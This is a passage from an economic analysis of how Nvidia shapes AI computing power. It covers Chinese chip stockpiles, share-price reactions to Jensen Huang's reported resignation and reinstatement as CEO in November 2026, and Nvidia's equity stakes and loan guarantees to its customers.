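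- *Stockpiles.* High-Flyer, the investment fund behind DeepSeek, had assembled about 10,000 A100s before the controls began, and Chinese companies bought A800s and H800s while that was legal.
- *Rented capacity.* Chinese companies can rent Nvidia's chips in data centres abroad, and Epoch leaves this out of its figure for China.

All three mean that Chinese developers had more computing power than the official figures suggest. The seven-month lag therefore resulted from restricted access to Nvidia's chips, and a complete ban could have had a larger effect.

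### Eleven days without Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and had led it ever since, resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026. Mint reports that Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 14% that day and closed 4.3% lower. Shares in Broadcom, AMD and several large cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips rose. Intel's shares also rose, according to ABC News, and *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's exit jolts tech world, raises AI concerns* (Banerjee, 2026) reports that three Chinese chip designers gained nearly 10% each.

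These movements suggest that investors expected some customers to move their orders from Nvidia to AMD. If investors had thought that AI would stall without Huang, they would have sold AMD as well. Chester Spatt, a finance professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that he expected the rivals' gains to be smaller than Nvidia's losses, which would make the substitution only partial.

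Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that the board had refused his offer to return only days earlier, and that President Trump, who had urged it to reinstate him, claimed credit for his return. Huang also became president and a board member again, according to an Axios report with the same title (Peck, 2026).

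Shares in Nvidia's rivals rose when Jensen Huang returned as its CEO, though they should have fallen if investors had seen the rivals only as substitutes for Nvidia. The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports that Nvidia gained 31.5% that day and an index of chip companies gained 14%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026) reports gains of 6.85% for AMD and 16.34% for Intel.

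AMD rose only half as much as the index, which includes Nvidia, so the general rally may still have hidden some substitution. But investors seemed to think a healthy Nvidia was good for most of the industry. Companies that depend on Nvidia's money showed the same pattern on both days. CoreWeave, a cloud company that Nvidia supports, fell when Huang left and rose 22.3% when he came back.

Neither day's share movement isolates the effect of that day's news. Nvidia's shares had already fallen a long way before the resignation, so 4.3% can't be the whole effect of his departure. Between the two dates, investors also faced an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting, reported by Reuters, and doubts about spending on AI. RMF24's *Gwałtowne spadki na Wall Street. Najgorszy tydzień od pandemii* reports that chip shares fell by more than 10% on 20 November alone, and that AMD was also hurt by separate news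 about chips reaching Chinese companies under sanctions.

Even a clean experiment would have shown little about the pace of AI, because orders that move from Nvidia to AMD can change both companies' share prices a lot without changing how much computing power developers get. The news was also about one manager, and Nvidia still had its engineers, its software and its capacity at TSMC's factories. That week it shipped chips it had designed years before, and no developer had to train a model without Nvidia during those eleven days.

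### Paying customers to buy chips

The fall in CoreWeave's shares reflects Nvidia's newer role as a source of finance. Henriques (2026), in *Chipping away at the myth of the indispensable company*, reports that Nvidia's stakes in other companies had grown from about \$7 billion to \$99 billion. Nvidia had also conditionally guaranteed up to \$105 billion in leases for OpenAI's campus in Ohio and backed up to \$125 billion of a \$500 billion programme to finance AI data centres. Nvidia pays out on the guarantees only if somebody defaults, so these figures can't be added up as spending.

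Nvidia's high margin makes it attractive for the company to invest in developers that buy its chips. Suppose it pays \$10 billion for a stake in a developer, which spends all the money on Nvidia's chips. At a gross margin of 75%, the chips cost \$2.5 billion to make. If Nvidia could not have sold them to anyone else, it has in effect bought a \$10 billion stake for \$2.5 billion, and the developer has chips that it could not otherwise have afforded.

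A guarantee makes loans cheaper. If lenders would charge a young data-centre company 12% interest, but accept 7% when Nvidia promises to cover the payments, the company saves \$500 million a year on a \$10 billion loan. Some projects go ahead only because of such savings. Christopher Brown of Synovus Securities told Reuters that much of the industry's borrowing was possible only because of Nvidia's support, and Banerjee describes a fear among investors that the AI boom would lose momentum if Nvidia withdrew that support.

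Nvidia supplied some of the money spent on its own chips, so it partly caused the demand for them. When growth in computing power is divided between spending and better hardware, Nvidia's part of the spending seems to belong to customers and investors. Without Nvidia, both the chips and the finance would be gone, so an estimate based only on whether another company could supply the chips will overstate how easily Nvidia could be replaced.

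Nvidia's financing of its customers can't explain the surge of 2023, because it became very large only after years of rapid growth. Its largest customers were companies like Microsoft and Meta, which didn't need its money. Bret Greenstein, of the consultancy West Monroe, told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not created the demand for AI chips, and for most of the boom he seems to be right.

Nvidia's financing may also have affected who got the chips more than how many there were. In a shortage, Nvidia could have sold the same \$10 billion of chips to Microsoft. Its investment then shifts computing power from one company to another, which speeds up AI only if the new owner uses it better. Nvidia has a reason to favor the companies it finances, because most of them don't design rival chips, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft do.

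Henriques reports that Nvidia paused some of its guarantees for cloud companies in late August 2026. If those companies now order far fewer chips than similar companies that never had a guarantee, and no other buyers take the chips they would have bought, then the guarantees were adding to the world's computing power.
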